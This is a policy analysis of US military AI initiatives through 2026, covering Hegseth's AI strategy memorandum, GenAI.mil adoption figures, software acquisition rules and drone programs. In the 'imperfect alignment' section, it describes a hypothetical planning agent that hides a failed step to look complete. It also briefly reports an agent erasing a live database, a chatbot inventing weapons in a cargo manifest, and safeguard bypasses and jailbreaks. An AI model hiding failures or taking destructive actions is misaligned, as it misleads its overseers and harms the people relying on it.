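- An "AI test range" was to be part of the computing plan that Trump ordered in NSPM-11. The White House made the range subject to available funds. The plan was due on September 3, 2026, and no version appears to be public.

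### Emergency computing and secure data centers

The military rents much of its computing power from companies that also serve banks, hospitals and AI developers. The White House wanted the Pentagon to sign agreements with these companies that would give the military priority access in a national emergency. The agreements would settle in advance how much capacity the military could claim and which customers' work the provider would set aside.

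Stanley did not mention any such agreements in May 2026. He said the department was working with industry to use capacity that was already available, which is a peacetime arrangement. He also described the danger of attacks on data centers, which could destroy the capacity that a priority agreement is meant to secure. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

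The AI Action Plan called for data centers able to resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors" for the government's most sensitive work. The White House asked the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and the Commerce Department's standards institute (NIST) to write technical standards for these centers, and told agencies to make more use of classified computing.

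NIST has since issued an initial draft, SP 800-239, that analyzes threats to AI data centers and offers basic recommendations. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency has opened its first enterprise cloud for secret nuclear data, but the Wilson Center found no published usage figures.

Congress added binding rules in the 2026 NDAA. Section 1513 requires physical and cybersecurity standards for the Pentagon's AI, which will become terms in the relevant contracts, according to Lawfare. Section 6601 orders the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

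The Pentagon's own construction plan is larger than anything in the Action Plan. Stanley called it the "AI Arsenal" and described three tiers:

- national centers of at least 100 megawatts to train large models on classified data;
- regional centers of at least 10 megawatts to adapt models to a particular theater;
- portable units of up to one megawatt for use near the front, even without a network connection.

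He did not name a finished center. Wilkins (2026) reports in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* that the Army offered land at nine bases for data centers in November 2026, but was looking for commercial developers to take long leases and build their own power plants. A commercial data center on an Army base may not be secure enough for classified work.

### Research, testing and incident response

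DARPA was to lead a research program with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing center within NIST. The program would study interpretability (how a model arrives at its output), control (keeping AI systems under human direction), and robustness (the ability to withstand attack). The Pentagon and other agencies were also to hold a hackathon in which academics would probe AI systems for weaknesses.

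The House Science Committee's January 2026 paper lists several projects that the National Science Foundation started after the plan came out, but for the DARPA program it only repeats the recommendation. The Wilson Center's account does not discuss the program. The four qualities that Trump told agencies to research in NSPM-11 do not include interpretability, although it could help with all of them.

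The plan also called for CAISI to lead the government's evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Biden had used the same civilian institute for voluntary testing, and the commerce secretary renamed and restructured it in June 2025.

CAISI has published evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It has also published a preliminary study, with Britain's AI Security Institute, of the hacking skills of a third Chinese model, Kimi K3. This work covers the part of the recommendation about adversaries' AI but reveals little about the American models the Pentagon buys. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results.

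The White House had proposed partnering with developers on American models. Trump's June 2, 2026 order left testing voluntary but gave the National Security Agency a leading role. The same month, the administration used export controls to restrict foreign access to a new Anthropic model after the company's partners reported ways around its safeguards. Whitford and Dress (2026) argued in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the government's response to security flaws had "veered" from the plan and unsettled the market.

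The plan's incident response recommendations covered AI systems that fail or come under attack. NIST was to work with industry to add AI to the standards that emergency cyber teams follow. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was to revise its response playbooks so that security officers consult their agency's chief AI officer. The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were to encourage agencies to share information about AI vulnerabilities.

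Wilkins recounts a case, revealed in September 2026, that shows why AI incident response is needed. Commanders nearly sent a strike team to seize a Chinese cargo ship because a chatbot had invented nuclear weapons in the ship's manifest. The White House defined "AI incident response" in NSPM-11 to cover technical malfunctions as well as attacks, but the term appears nowhere else in the public text. The term may be used in the classified annex, or it may be left over from an earlier draft.

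Congress came closer to a requirement in section 1512 of the 2026 NDAA, which orders the Pentagon to adopt a department-wide security policy for AI. The policy must address threats such as data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) and jailbreaks (prompts that defeat its safeguards).

| Item | Who was to act | Later order or law | What exists by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workforce skills | Pentagon | NDAA section 1515; curriculum under NSPM-11 | More than 30,000 people trained through GenAI.mil by May |
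| Virtual proving ground | Pentagon | Sandbox task force in NDAA section 1534; test range under NSPM-11 | Related simulation project; no proving ground of that name apparent |
| Workflow automation | Pentagon | AI strategy memorandum | Over 60,000 agents by May; classification pilot since October |
| Emergency computing | Pentagon, with cloud companies | None identified | No agreements mentioned in Stanley's testimony |
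| Senior Military Colleges | No lead named | None identified | New school at the Naval Academy, which is not one of the six |
| High-security data centers | Pentagon, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | NDAA sections 1513 and 6601; computing plan under NSPM-11 | Draft NIST guidance; one new classified cloud; Pentagon centers planned |
| Interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with CAISI and the National Science Foundation | Research priorities in NSPM-11, without interpretability | DARPA program not discussed in the Wilson Center's account |
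| Frontier model evaluation | CAISI, with other agencies | June 2, 2026 order | Published tests of Chinese models; voluntary process for American ones |
| Incident response | NIST, Homeland Security, Pentagon, intelligence director | Related security policy in NDAA section 1512; term defined in NSPM-11 | Playbooks not discussed in the Wilson Center's account |

The 2026 NDAA authorizes or requires work, but agencies generally need a separate appropriation to pay for it.

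### A safety agenda under another name?

Some safety advocates welcomed parts of the plan in July 2025. In it, the White House acknowledged that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output," and that this made advanced AI hard to use where lives were at stake. It also asked the Pentagon to keep refining its Responsible AI guidance, much of which dated from Biden's term. A researcher at IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, called the emphasis on secure and reliable military systems "a particular strength." Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the DARPA research and compared the proposed evaluations to drug approvals. That comparison is too generous, because a company cannot sell a new drug without approval, while nothing in the plan would stop a developer from releasing a model that CAISI had never tested.

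Reliability is also only part of safety, because a surveillance tool that does what its operators want can still be used against the wrong people. None of the plan's military items limited how the armed forces could use AI. This had no immediate effect because Biden's list of prohibited uses was still in force at the time, but the White House had proposed nothing to replace that list.

Other critics doubted that agencies could deliver even the reliability work. Montgomery and Siskind (2025), of the hawkish think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, credited the White House with admitting how powerful and opaque the best models were, but found many parts of the plan "incomplete or unrealistic." EDUCAUSE Review's *Trump AI Action Plan* questioned whether agencies could carry out the plan quickly after cuts to their staff and budgets. Raj Korpan, in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump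 administration's AI action plan*, accused the administration of "gutting" the National Science Foundation, DARPA's intended partner on interpretability.

The critics were largely right about the results, but the lack of deadlines cannot fully explain them. GenAI.mil had no deadline in the plan either, and it passed a million users within ten months. The computing plan that was to include the AI test range did have a deadline but does not appear to have been published. The Pentagon's leaders badly wanted staff to use AI, while the safety items had no comparable backing. Interpretability research is also slower and less visible than signing up users, so some of the difference would have appeared under any administration.

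Congress has since turned part of the reliability agenda into law. Section 1533 of the 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to form a team to oversee AI models and to write a department-wide framework for assessing them, with standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with the ethical principles. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists deadlines of June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for the framework. Stanley did not mention the team when he testified a month before it was due.

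## The January 2026 AI strategy memorandum

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the AI strategy memorandum on January 9, 2026. He cited the AI Action Plan but added deadlines and officials to enforce them, which the plan lacked. The Department of War (2026) addressed the six-page document to senior Pentagon leaders and the combatant commands, which run military operations in a particular region or field. The Pentagon issued two related memorandums the same day, one on its innovation offices, and Hegseth gave a speech on January 12, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's alert for contractors.

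Hegseth wanted an "AI-first" force, one that redesigns its work around AI instead of adding AI to existing routines. According to an essay by Annett and Giordano for the National Defense University, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has argued that the military historically deployed too little AI. The memorandum attributes much of this to the department's own procedures. Most of its orders address project delays, such as waits for data, security approval, testing or a contract.

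### The seven pace-setting projects

Hegseth chose seven "pace-setting projects" to demonstrate the new speed. Three are for combat, two for intelligence and two for general use across the department.

- *Swarm Forge* brings elite units and technology companies together to find, test and expand new ways of fighting with AI, and against it. The work has so far centered on groups of small drones.
- *Agent Network* develops AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles, up to "kill chain execution." A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it.
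- *Ender's Foundry* speeds up combat simulation and passes the results back to developers and troops.
- *Open Arsenal* is meant to turn technical intelligence about an enemy's equipment into weapons "in hours not years." That could be realistic for a software change to a radar jammer, but not for a new missile.
- *Project Grant* is supposed to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results." Hegseth did not explain what kind of pressure he meant.
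- *GenAI.mil* gives the department's three million military and civilian personnel access to commercial frontier models, eventually at every classification level. It was already a month old when he signed the memorandum.
- *Enterprise Agents* is to write a "playbook" for building AI agents that handle office work.

Each project has a single accountable leader and a sponsoring organization. The leaders must show their progress every month to the deputy secretary and Michael. The first demonstration of each system, by the units that would eventually take it over, was due within six months, by July 9, 2026. The CDAO said on its website that Andrew Mapes, its acting second-in-command, oversaw all the projects, but it did not name the seven leaders.

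Hegseth wanted the rest of the department to copy these projects. Every service, combatant command and defense agency had 30 days to pick at least three more projects to speed up, and the CDAO was to rank them all by speed and impact.

### How the memorandum was supposed to save time

Each part of the department had 30 days to give the CDAO a current catalog of its data. The CDAO may order the release of any department data to people with the right clearance and a valid purpose. An office that refuses a CDAO request must justify the refusal to Michael within seven days, and he can resolve the dispute or take it to the deputy secretary. This rule covers only CDAO requests, so other units need the CDAO's support to benefit from it.

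Access does not guarantee that the data is usable. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Mapes said that none of the department's AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order." The Pentagon had just split Advana, its biggest data platform, into three programs after the platform filled up with tools that served few people outside the offices using them.

The CDAO must arrange with AI companies for their latest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release. Hegseth made this a "primary procurement criterion" for future models. A new version can behave differently from the one it replaces, so the 30 days have to cover new testing and security checks as well as installation. Trump's June 2026 order sought early access to models, which could give the Pentagon up to 30 more days if the National Security Agency shared what it learned.

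Hegseth told Michael to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly, with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements" and escalate other obstacles for immediate decision. The "blockers" he wanted removed included limits on data sharing, security authorizations, testing and certification, and rules for contracting and hiring. He told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war."

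Many of the Pentagon's AI safeguards are non-statutory, including the ethical principles, the Responsible AI pathway and Directive 3000.09, and Hegseth did not exempt any of them from the board's waivers. He also did not require the board to put its waivers in writing, limit how long they last or report them to Congress. Michael oversees both the board and the office running the pace-setting projects, so he has an interest in granting the projects' requests for waivers.

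The board cannot waive laws, and it cannot override the president because the defense secretary has no such authority to delegate. In January 2026 the president's rules still included Biden's twelve practices for high-impact AI, which had their own waiver process. Since June the president's rules have included NSPM-11's requirement to test all AI that agencies adopt. *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney's Naval Postgraduate School paper for program managers, discusses Hegseth's demand for speed alongside the binding requirements of the 2026 NDAA. A manager who meets the 30-day target still has to comply with the law and the president's rules.

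The CDAO must measure how much people use each AI system and how the system affects the mission. The department is to use these figures as its main basis for deciding which systems to give more money and which to retire. The Pentagon's cost office will also review funding for exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

Usage figures can show that nobody wants a product, but they favor tools for common tasks. An email assistant will have more users than software that warns of a rare reactor fault. Commanders can also raise the numbers by telling their staff to log in. Measuring the effect on the mission would correct for these problems, but it is much harder than counting users.

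### One tool under the old rules and the new

Suppose an Army maintenance unit wants software that predicts which trucks are about to break down. The unit needs a defense agency's repair records and a commercial language model to explain the predictions to mechanics.

Under the old rules, the unit would ask the agency for its records and might wait a long time. Once the unit had the data and a supplier, it would need an authorization to operate, an official's decision that the software is secure enough for a military network. The applicant has to document what the system can do, and reviewers assess its risks. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How ’26 Defense Policy Bill Takes Aim at Speed* reports that this can take months, or a year or more. A Defense Innovation Unit official called the process "a tremendous barrier" in Defense One's *Pentagon’s innovation arm looks beyond acquisition reform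 to speed commercial tech buying* (2025). If a Navy unit wanted the same software, its own officials might repeat the review. By the time the mechanics could log in, the developer might have replaced the language model with a better one.

Under Hegseth's rules, the unit would take its request to the CDAO. If the agency refused to release the records, it would have seven days to explain why. If another part of the military had already authorized the software, the unit could rely on that approval instead of starting again, an arrangement called reciprocity. If a department rule still stood in the way, the unit's sponsor could raise it at the next monthly meeting of the Barrier Removal Board. After fielding, the supplier would deliver new models within 30 days of release, and the CDAO would count how many mechanics used the tool.

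The new rules would save the most time for software that had already passed a security review somewhere. Someone still has to do the first review, and Hegseth set no deadline for it and did not promise more reviewers. Much of the time saved on a completely new tool would have to come from less checking. House members took a different approach in their version of the 2026 NDAA, proposing mandatory time limits for authorizing cloud software and a board to hear appeals.

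A faster process makes sense for the truck software, because a wrong prediction might lead to an unnecessary inspection or a tow. Hegseth's rules make no exception for software that recommends targets.

### The risks of "imperfect alignment"

In a passage headed "Speed Wins," Hegseth told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually refers to whether a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. A misaligned planning agent might, for example, hide a failed step because its training rewarded plans that looked complete.

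In offices, "alignment" also commonly means agreement between organizations or policies, and Hegseth uses related words this way elsewhere in the memorandum. He calls his order "aligned with America's AI Action Plan" and wants existing guidance to align with it. On this reading, he meant that offices should act before everyone agrees. The surrounding sentences, which concern learning speed and adoption rates, fit this reading. But a reader who knows the AI field would naturally take a sentence about the risks of military AI in the technical sense, and an official could use it to justify fielding a system with known faults in its behavior.

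The claim can reasonably be defended even in the technical sense. No one knows how to build a perfectly aligned frontier model, so a military that insisted on one would never use any. Delay also does harm, which is easy to overlook because no one investigates an accident that better software might have prevented. Some faults appear only when people use a system for real work, and quick updates let developers fix them. Michael made a practical version of this argument in DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). He said there was "risk in everything" and compared the rules for GenAI.mil to those for a web browser, which employees can also misuse.

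This supports accepting some imperfection, but it does not establish how much, which depends on the task. More imperfection is acceptable in drafting job descriptions, where an employee can correct mistakes, than in targeting, where misidentifying a building can kill civilians. Errors by a general-purpose tool can also affect decisions this serious, as when commanders nearly seized a Chinese cargo ship because of information a chatbot had made up.

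Hegseth also gave the Pentagon few ways to learn whether his comparison was correct. Testing could reveal how large the risks are, but he listed it among the possible blockers. The monthly reports must focus on deployment speed, and he did not ask for a count of errors or harmful behavior. Fast updates to a shared model can also spread a new fault to every command at once.

AI agents make the problem harder because they act on a user's behalf. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defense intelligence security official was enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents, but acknowledged that tracking how each one performs was a major challenge. Governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Illia Pashkov, who runs a company in the field and edits a publication about agents, said agents could do weeks of analysts'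 work in an afternoon. He also described a company whose agent had erased a live database. The software executive Vishal Sikka argued that language models cannot do tasks that need more computation than they perform for each word or fragment of text. That limit is less serious for current agents, which can spread hard problems over many steps and use other software, but more steps also give an agent more chances to go wrong unnoticed.

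Hegseth's claim is therefore persuasive for office tools whose mistakes people can catch and reverse, but much weaker for targeting, where he offered no evidence that a few months' delay would do more harm than a serious error. Five months later, Trump partly narrowed the tolerance for imperfect alignment in NSPM-11, which required military AI to be steerable and controllable and which outranks Hegseth's memorandum.

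### A new definition of responsible AI

Hegseth titled his passage on responsible AI "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism." He wrote that the models the Pentagon buys must not contain "ideological 'tuning'" that stops them from giving objectively truthful answers, and must be free of usage policies that could limit lawful military applications. He ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts within 180 days.

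The 2020 principles mostly concern the department's own conduct, such as how it tests its systems, while Hegseth's two demands cover how a company trained its model and what terms it attaches. A targeting model could meet both demands without anyone having measured how often it mistakes a school for a barracks.

He did not repeal or mention the principles, but he told the CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, which gave the office a reason to rewrite the programs built on those principles. The conflict is clearest with the "equitable" principle, which commits the department to minimizing unintended bias. An engineer who adjusts a model to recognize women's faces as reliably as men's is following that principle and making the model more accurate, but another official might call the adjustment ideological.

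The CDAO had until April 9 to create benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a "primary procurement criterion." Hegseth gave the speed of model updates the same status and did not say which should prevail if the newest model scored worse on objectivity. A model's objectivity on disputed political questions is harder to judge than its factual accuracy, which is relatively easy to test on questions with known answers. Buyers would need an agreed method to compare suppliers fairly. No such benchmark appears to be public.

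### What the projects had produced by December 2026

In May 2026, four months after the memorandum, Federal News Network reported that the CDAO had rolled out only one of the seven projects, GenAI.mil.

| Project | Public evidence by December 2026 | Demonstration due July 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | 25 companies chosen for a June drone event | Scheduled in time; no published results apparent |
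| Agent Network | Launched June 25 with three combatant commands | Launched in time; no published test results apparent |
| Ender's Foundry | Described to Congress as in development | None apparent |
| Open Arsenal | Navy hackathon in June | None apparent |
| Project Grant | Short official descriptions | None apparent |
| GenAI.mil | In wide use | Done |
| Enterprise Agents | Navy hackathon in June; staff build agents on GenAI.mil | No separate demonstration apparent |

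*Swarm Forge* is the best documented of the combat projects. The CDAO solicited small drones from different makers that could work as a group where jamming disrupts communications. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* reports that at least four drones had to fly at once and complete entire missions, such as finding and attacking a target, with "minimal operator intervention" but under "meaningful human command." The CDAO planned a test event, or "Crucible," every quarter and wanted successful swarms ready for military units within 90 days.

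The solicitation also sought drones that could learn during a mission, changing the kinds of objects they recognize and the confidence level required to identify one. This could help when an enemy changes its camouflage, but it could also make a swarm behave differently in combat than it did in testing. A 90-day schedule leaves little time to study those differences.

The CDAO received 133 submissions and chose 25 companies for an event at Camp Blanding, Florida, on June 22–26 (Jamison, 2026, *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*). They ranged from Lockheed Martin and Palantir to small startups. Some would only observe, but all were to receive contracts for further work.

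The Pentagon launched Agent Network on June 25, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, two weeks before the demonstration deadline. Its partners are the military commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, and its main contractors are Palantir and the startup Lumbra. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds." They say the system does not select or strike targets on its own, and they promise rigorous testing throughout development and fielding.

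Two weeks earlier, Michael had said that people still developed target lists "independent of AI" and that AI helped only with questions such as when to strike. Agent Network makes that separation harder to maintain. A commander makes the final choice, but the agents select which of thousands of reports to highlight and which options to show, so the commander may never learn of the best option if the agents omit it.

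Less is public about the other projects. The CDAO invited personnel to a Navy hackathon in San Diego on June 16–19 that would support *Open Arsenal* and *Enterprise Agents*. No demonstration results appear to be public for *Ender's Foundry* or *Project Grant*. Intelligence projects are often secret, so their leaders may have met the deadline privately, but there is no public evidence that any weapon went from intelligence to the field in hours.

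### GenAI.mil and its user figures

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models, for sensitive but unclassified work. The rollout was so hasty that some employees thought the pop-up announcing it was a hack, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But by early February, GenAI.mil had 1.1 million unique users and five services had made it their preferred AI platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

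A unique user is anyone who has used the platform even once, so the number can keep rising even if most people try it and stop. Officials often compare it with about 80,000 earlier users of generative AI in the department, but they date that baseline differently. Michael placed it in December 2025, while his deputy, James Mazol, placed it at the start of Trump's second term. Those 80,000 people used other systems, some of them built in military laboratories. The comparison shows that access expanded enormously, but not how much regular use grew.

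On June 12, Michael said that 1.5 million of the department's 3.5 million people were using AI "every day." Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported this as 1.5 million daily users of GenAI.mil. That is very unlikely given the platform's own numbers. Three weeks earlier, officials had reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts in the five and a half months since launch, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). That averages roughly two prompts per user per week, or about 350,000 prompts a day, far too few for 1.5 million daily users even if each entered only one. The CDAO made the narrower claim that over 1.6 million personnel "have used" the platform.

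Harper reported that in September, Mazol said 1.7 million of three million personnel, or 57%, had used GenAI.mil. Mazol estimated that about half a million used it "pretty much every day," which would be about 17% of the workforce. That is still a large number for a platform less than a year old.

*GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes its figure to a top Pentagon official. That figure conflicts with Mazol's count from the same week, in which only 1.7 million people had ever tried the platform. Mazol may have been using an old number, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same total on July 2. The addition of two popular chatbots at the end of August may also have brought in new people. Officials would have to publish how they count users to resolve the discrepancy.

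Officials' counts of AI agents vary even more. One official put the number at 100,000 in April, but Stanley told Congress in May that staff had deployed more than 60,000. The CDAO later claimed "hundreds of thousands" within six months of launch. Some counts may include every agent created, and others only those in use.

Michael said AI could cut the time to draft a report to Congress from 200 hours to five, but the Pentagon has not published a study of how often such drafts contain errors. About 50,000 people had signed up for training by June, and there was still a waiting list.

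GenAI.mil is also weak evidence that the memorandum's methods work. The platform was already running when Hegseth signed the memorandum, and it passed one million users within two months of launch, too soon for most of the new procedures to have had much effect. Michael himself attributed its adoption to employees already using AI at home and the Pentagon making it available at work.

### The 30-day rule and the targets without a public result

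The arrival of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil shows how hard the 30-day rule may be to meet. The Pentagon announced in early February that OpenAI would join the platform (Department of War, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*). By June, OpenAI expected a launch in "early July" (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). ChatGPT joined on August 31, together with xAI's Grok, nearly seven months after the announcement. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that months of security testing had come first.

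This does not prove that the Pentagon broke the rule, because adding a new supplier takes more work than updating a model from an existing one. The delay also suggests that officials did not waive the security checks to meet a date. To judge the rule, outsiders would need to know when each model version became public and when it reached the military, but the department does not appear to publish those dates. The department had also not finished bringing frontier models to every classification level by September, when Mazol still described extending them to secret and top-secret networks as a plan.

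A shortage of computing power may become a bigger obstacle than paperwork. DefenseScoop reported in June that the Pentagon was requesting close to $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 to invest in supercomputers and modernize its computing infrastructure. Michael said the department needed more capacity to expand its uses of AI. In September, Stanley said it "scares me" that AI was going into everything without the capacity to run it, and he called for models of the right size for each task. That approach is hard to reconcile with a policy of giving everyone the newest models and funding the most-used tools.

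Several other deadlines passed without a clear public result. According to Air University, Hegseth said in a speech that Stanley's team would define its measures of deployment speed within 30 days, but the measures do not appear to be public. The lists of additional projects that each command and agency owed by February 8, and the data catalogs due the same day, do not appear to be public either. The Pentagon also does not appear to have published the Barrier Removal Board's members, its decisions or the number of requirements it has waived.

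## Orders to buy and field software and drones faster

Hegseth began trying to speed up military purchasing ten months before he signed the AI strategy memorandum. His orders covered software, which includes most military AI, and small drones, some of which can steer themselves toward a target. The orders mostly shorten the time it takes to choose a supplier. Security approval and factory output have been harder to speed up.

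### The March 2025 software order

In a traditional program, the Pentagon writes a full set of requirements, awards a contract and tests the finished product, often years later. The software acquisition pathway, which Hegseth inherited, breaks the work into small releases. DAU's *Software Acquisition*, a guide from the Pentagon's university for procurement staff, describes joint teams of officials and contractors who consult users throughout and rely on automated testing. Troops can use the first release while the team writes later ones.

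On March 6, 2025, Hegseth told the whole department to adopt this pathway for the software in its weapons and business systems. The Department of Defense's *Directing Modern Software Acquisition to Maximize Lethality* (2025) calls it the "preferred" pathway, which leaves managers some room to choose another. It uses the stronger word "default" for two ways of finding and paying suppliers, commercial solutions openings and other transactions. In a commercial solutions opening, officials describe a problem and invite companies to propose products, instead of writing a detailed specification first. An other transaction is an agreement outside most federal procurement rules, which makes it easier to sign up companies that have never worked for the government.

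Neither method was new, and both remain subject to statutory conditions. Hegseth's order made them the starting point for any pathway program still in planning. He also barred the services and agencies from adding their own restrictive guidance unless a statute required it. Such guidance could have restored the approvals he was trying to remove.

The pathway suits AI because developers replace their models every few months. A team that already delivers regular updates can include a new model in one of them without starting another purchase.

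### The attempt to replace security approvals

A program could choose its supplier quickly and still wait months for its security approval, the authorization to operate. PilieroMazza, a law firm that advises contractors, cited a January 2025 report by the Defense Innovation Board, which found that manual reviews and heavy documentation were still delaying critical software.

On April 24, 2025, Katie Arrington, then performing the duties of the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed a memorandum to create a faster route for approving software. The Department of Defense's *Software Fast Track Initiative* describes a 90-day sprint to write clear security requirements, ways to verify them, and a process for the government to judge the remaining risk. According to DevX's *DoD launches SWFT program to modernize software acquisition*, Arrington said she was "blowing up" the rules behind the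 approvals and hoped that within a year she would never hear about authorizations to operate.

Under the fast track described in a July 2025 presentation by the DoD CIO (2025), an outside assessor would examine a supplier's software, the department would approve it, and automated tools would then monitor it continuously. Suppliers would know the criteria in advance and could gather their evidence before applying. Continuous monitoring could also reduce repeat reviews.

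Companies that commented on the idea said the evidence would involve too much data to manage without automation. Much of it would come from software bills of materials, which list every component in a program. Older military programs, some with code from the 1990s, would also struggle to meet the standards, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization*. The fast track would therefore help new cloud software most.

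The sprint was due to end in late July 2025, but it is unclear whether officials finished the framework on time. Seventeen months after Arrington's memorandum, the department's new software rules still included the old approvals, requiring officials to "issue and maintain an Authorization to Operate" for software bought by subscription.

In October 2026 the Army announced Project Gatekeeper, which will use AI to vet companies' code in an isolated environment before the software joins the Army's network (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*). If the project works, it would shorten the first security review, for which Hegseth's AI strategy had set no deadline. But the AI can miss flaws, so the time saved will depend on how much of its work people have to repeat.

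### "Accelerated Mission Software"

The new rules took effect on September 8, 2026. Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, had approved them on August 31 as a department instruction, which is standing policy. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) repeats Hegseth's preference for the software pathway and his two default contracting methods, and adds several ways to avoid duplicating work.

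Teams must look for existing software, open-source code and commercial products before they build anything. The services and the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, will maintain a shared catalog of approved tools and components. Each platform in the catalog must produce standard, machine-readable security evidence, and officials elsewhere in the department must accept it instead of ordering a redundant assessment. These requirements put into practice the reciprocity described in Hegseth's strategy.

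Davies also wanted testing to run throughout development rather than at "final gates". Independent testers are to accept automated test results that are realistic enough. She kept some separate checks, including periodic cyber tests by government staff independent of the developers. The instruction sets no deadline for officials to decide on an authorization.

It also does not cover software funded from research and early prototype budgets, where much experimental AI begins, until that software moves into acquisition or operational use.

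### Rules for code written by AI

Davies encouraged teams to use AI to write software but told them to treat its code as "unverified input." Developers remain fully accountable for code that an AI tool writes or changes. All of it must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by hand, including checks for subtle bugs, safety problems and possible copyright infringement.

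A person must review and approve any AI-written change to a function that is critical to security or safety. For example, if a Navy team uses an AI tool to rewrite the code that checks passwords in a program that tracks spare parts, a person has to approve the change. If the tool rearranges a report, the team still has to review and test the change but may automate much of that work.

Each service or agency designs its own review, so the effect of the rule depends heavily on which functions it considers critical. An AI tool can produce changes faster than people can read them, and the instruction sets no limit on how many one reviewer may approve. A manager under pressure to deliver could meet the rule with a very quick look.

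Other rules protect government data and make it easier to trace mistakes. Staff may not put nonpublic code or documents into a generative AI service unless it runs on the department's systems and has been approved. For work on the Pentagon's own software, suppliers must guarantee by contract that they will not use government data or prompts to train outside models. Teams must keep a record of the models, versions and important datasets they used. If a coding model repeatedly inserted a particular flaw, investigators could use those records to find other programs it was used on.

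The same passage of the instruction covers both AI used as a programming tool and AI built into the finished product, though most news coverage, such as Harper (2026), *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, focused on the first. For each AI capability in the product, teams must set measurable performance benchmarks, confirm that it meets them before deployment and monitor it in use. They must also minimize "unintended bias," wording close to the "equitable" principle of 2020, so Hegseth's January attack on "ideological" tuning had not removed the idea from the department's software rules. Units may request exceptions to the instruction, and its public text lists no conditions for granting them.

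### Small drones as consumables

Hegseth took a related approach to small drones in his "drone dominance" memorandum. He wanted the military to treat them as consumables, and he gave field commanders authority to buy them. A unit that treats drones like ammunition orders a batch, uses it and orders more, perhaps of a better design, instead of expecting to maintain each one for years and account for its loss, as it would with an aircraft.

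The largest purchases go through the Drone Dominance Program, which the Defense Innovation Unit runs. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* puts the program's budget at $1.1 billion for more than 200,000 small one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit a target. Most are first-person-view drones, flown by an operator who watches video from the drone.

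The Drone Dominance Program saves time by skipping most of the design phase. Companies bring drones they can already make to a competition called a Gauntlet, where military operators fly them. Officials rank the companies on drone performance, operator ratings and manufacturing capacity, then order from those at the top. The program published its first request on December 17, 2025 and began the first Gauntlet two months later. On March 5, its manager told senators that he would place orders within days, according to DroneXL (2026). That schedule would put the orders less than three months after the request, which is very fast for a military purchase of this size.

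Companies that lose can try again. Swarm Defense Technologies, Vector and XTEND won no orders in the first round, but all three placed in the top five in a category of the second.

These competitions are mainly about cheap hardware, and a person chooses the target, but some of the drones can finish an attack by themselves. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Gauntlet Phase 1* describes a version of the top-ranked Shrike drone that lets its operator mark a target up to a kilometer away. A tracking camera can then guide the drone to the target even if jamming cuts the operator's link. Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous features like this regardless of the drone's price.

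### Orders, prices and deliveries

The Pentagon planned to spend about $150 million on about 30,000 drones after the first Gauntlet, or about $5,000 each, according to UAS Vision's *British Company Tops Leaderboard for Pentagon’s Drone Dominance Program*. The Marine Corps paid about $2,125 each in a separate purchase of roughly 8,000 drones from Neros, a California startup that came second in the Gauntlet. The comparison is rough because the orders may include different equipment, but it suggests the program's early prices were not the lowest available.

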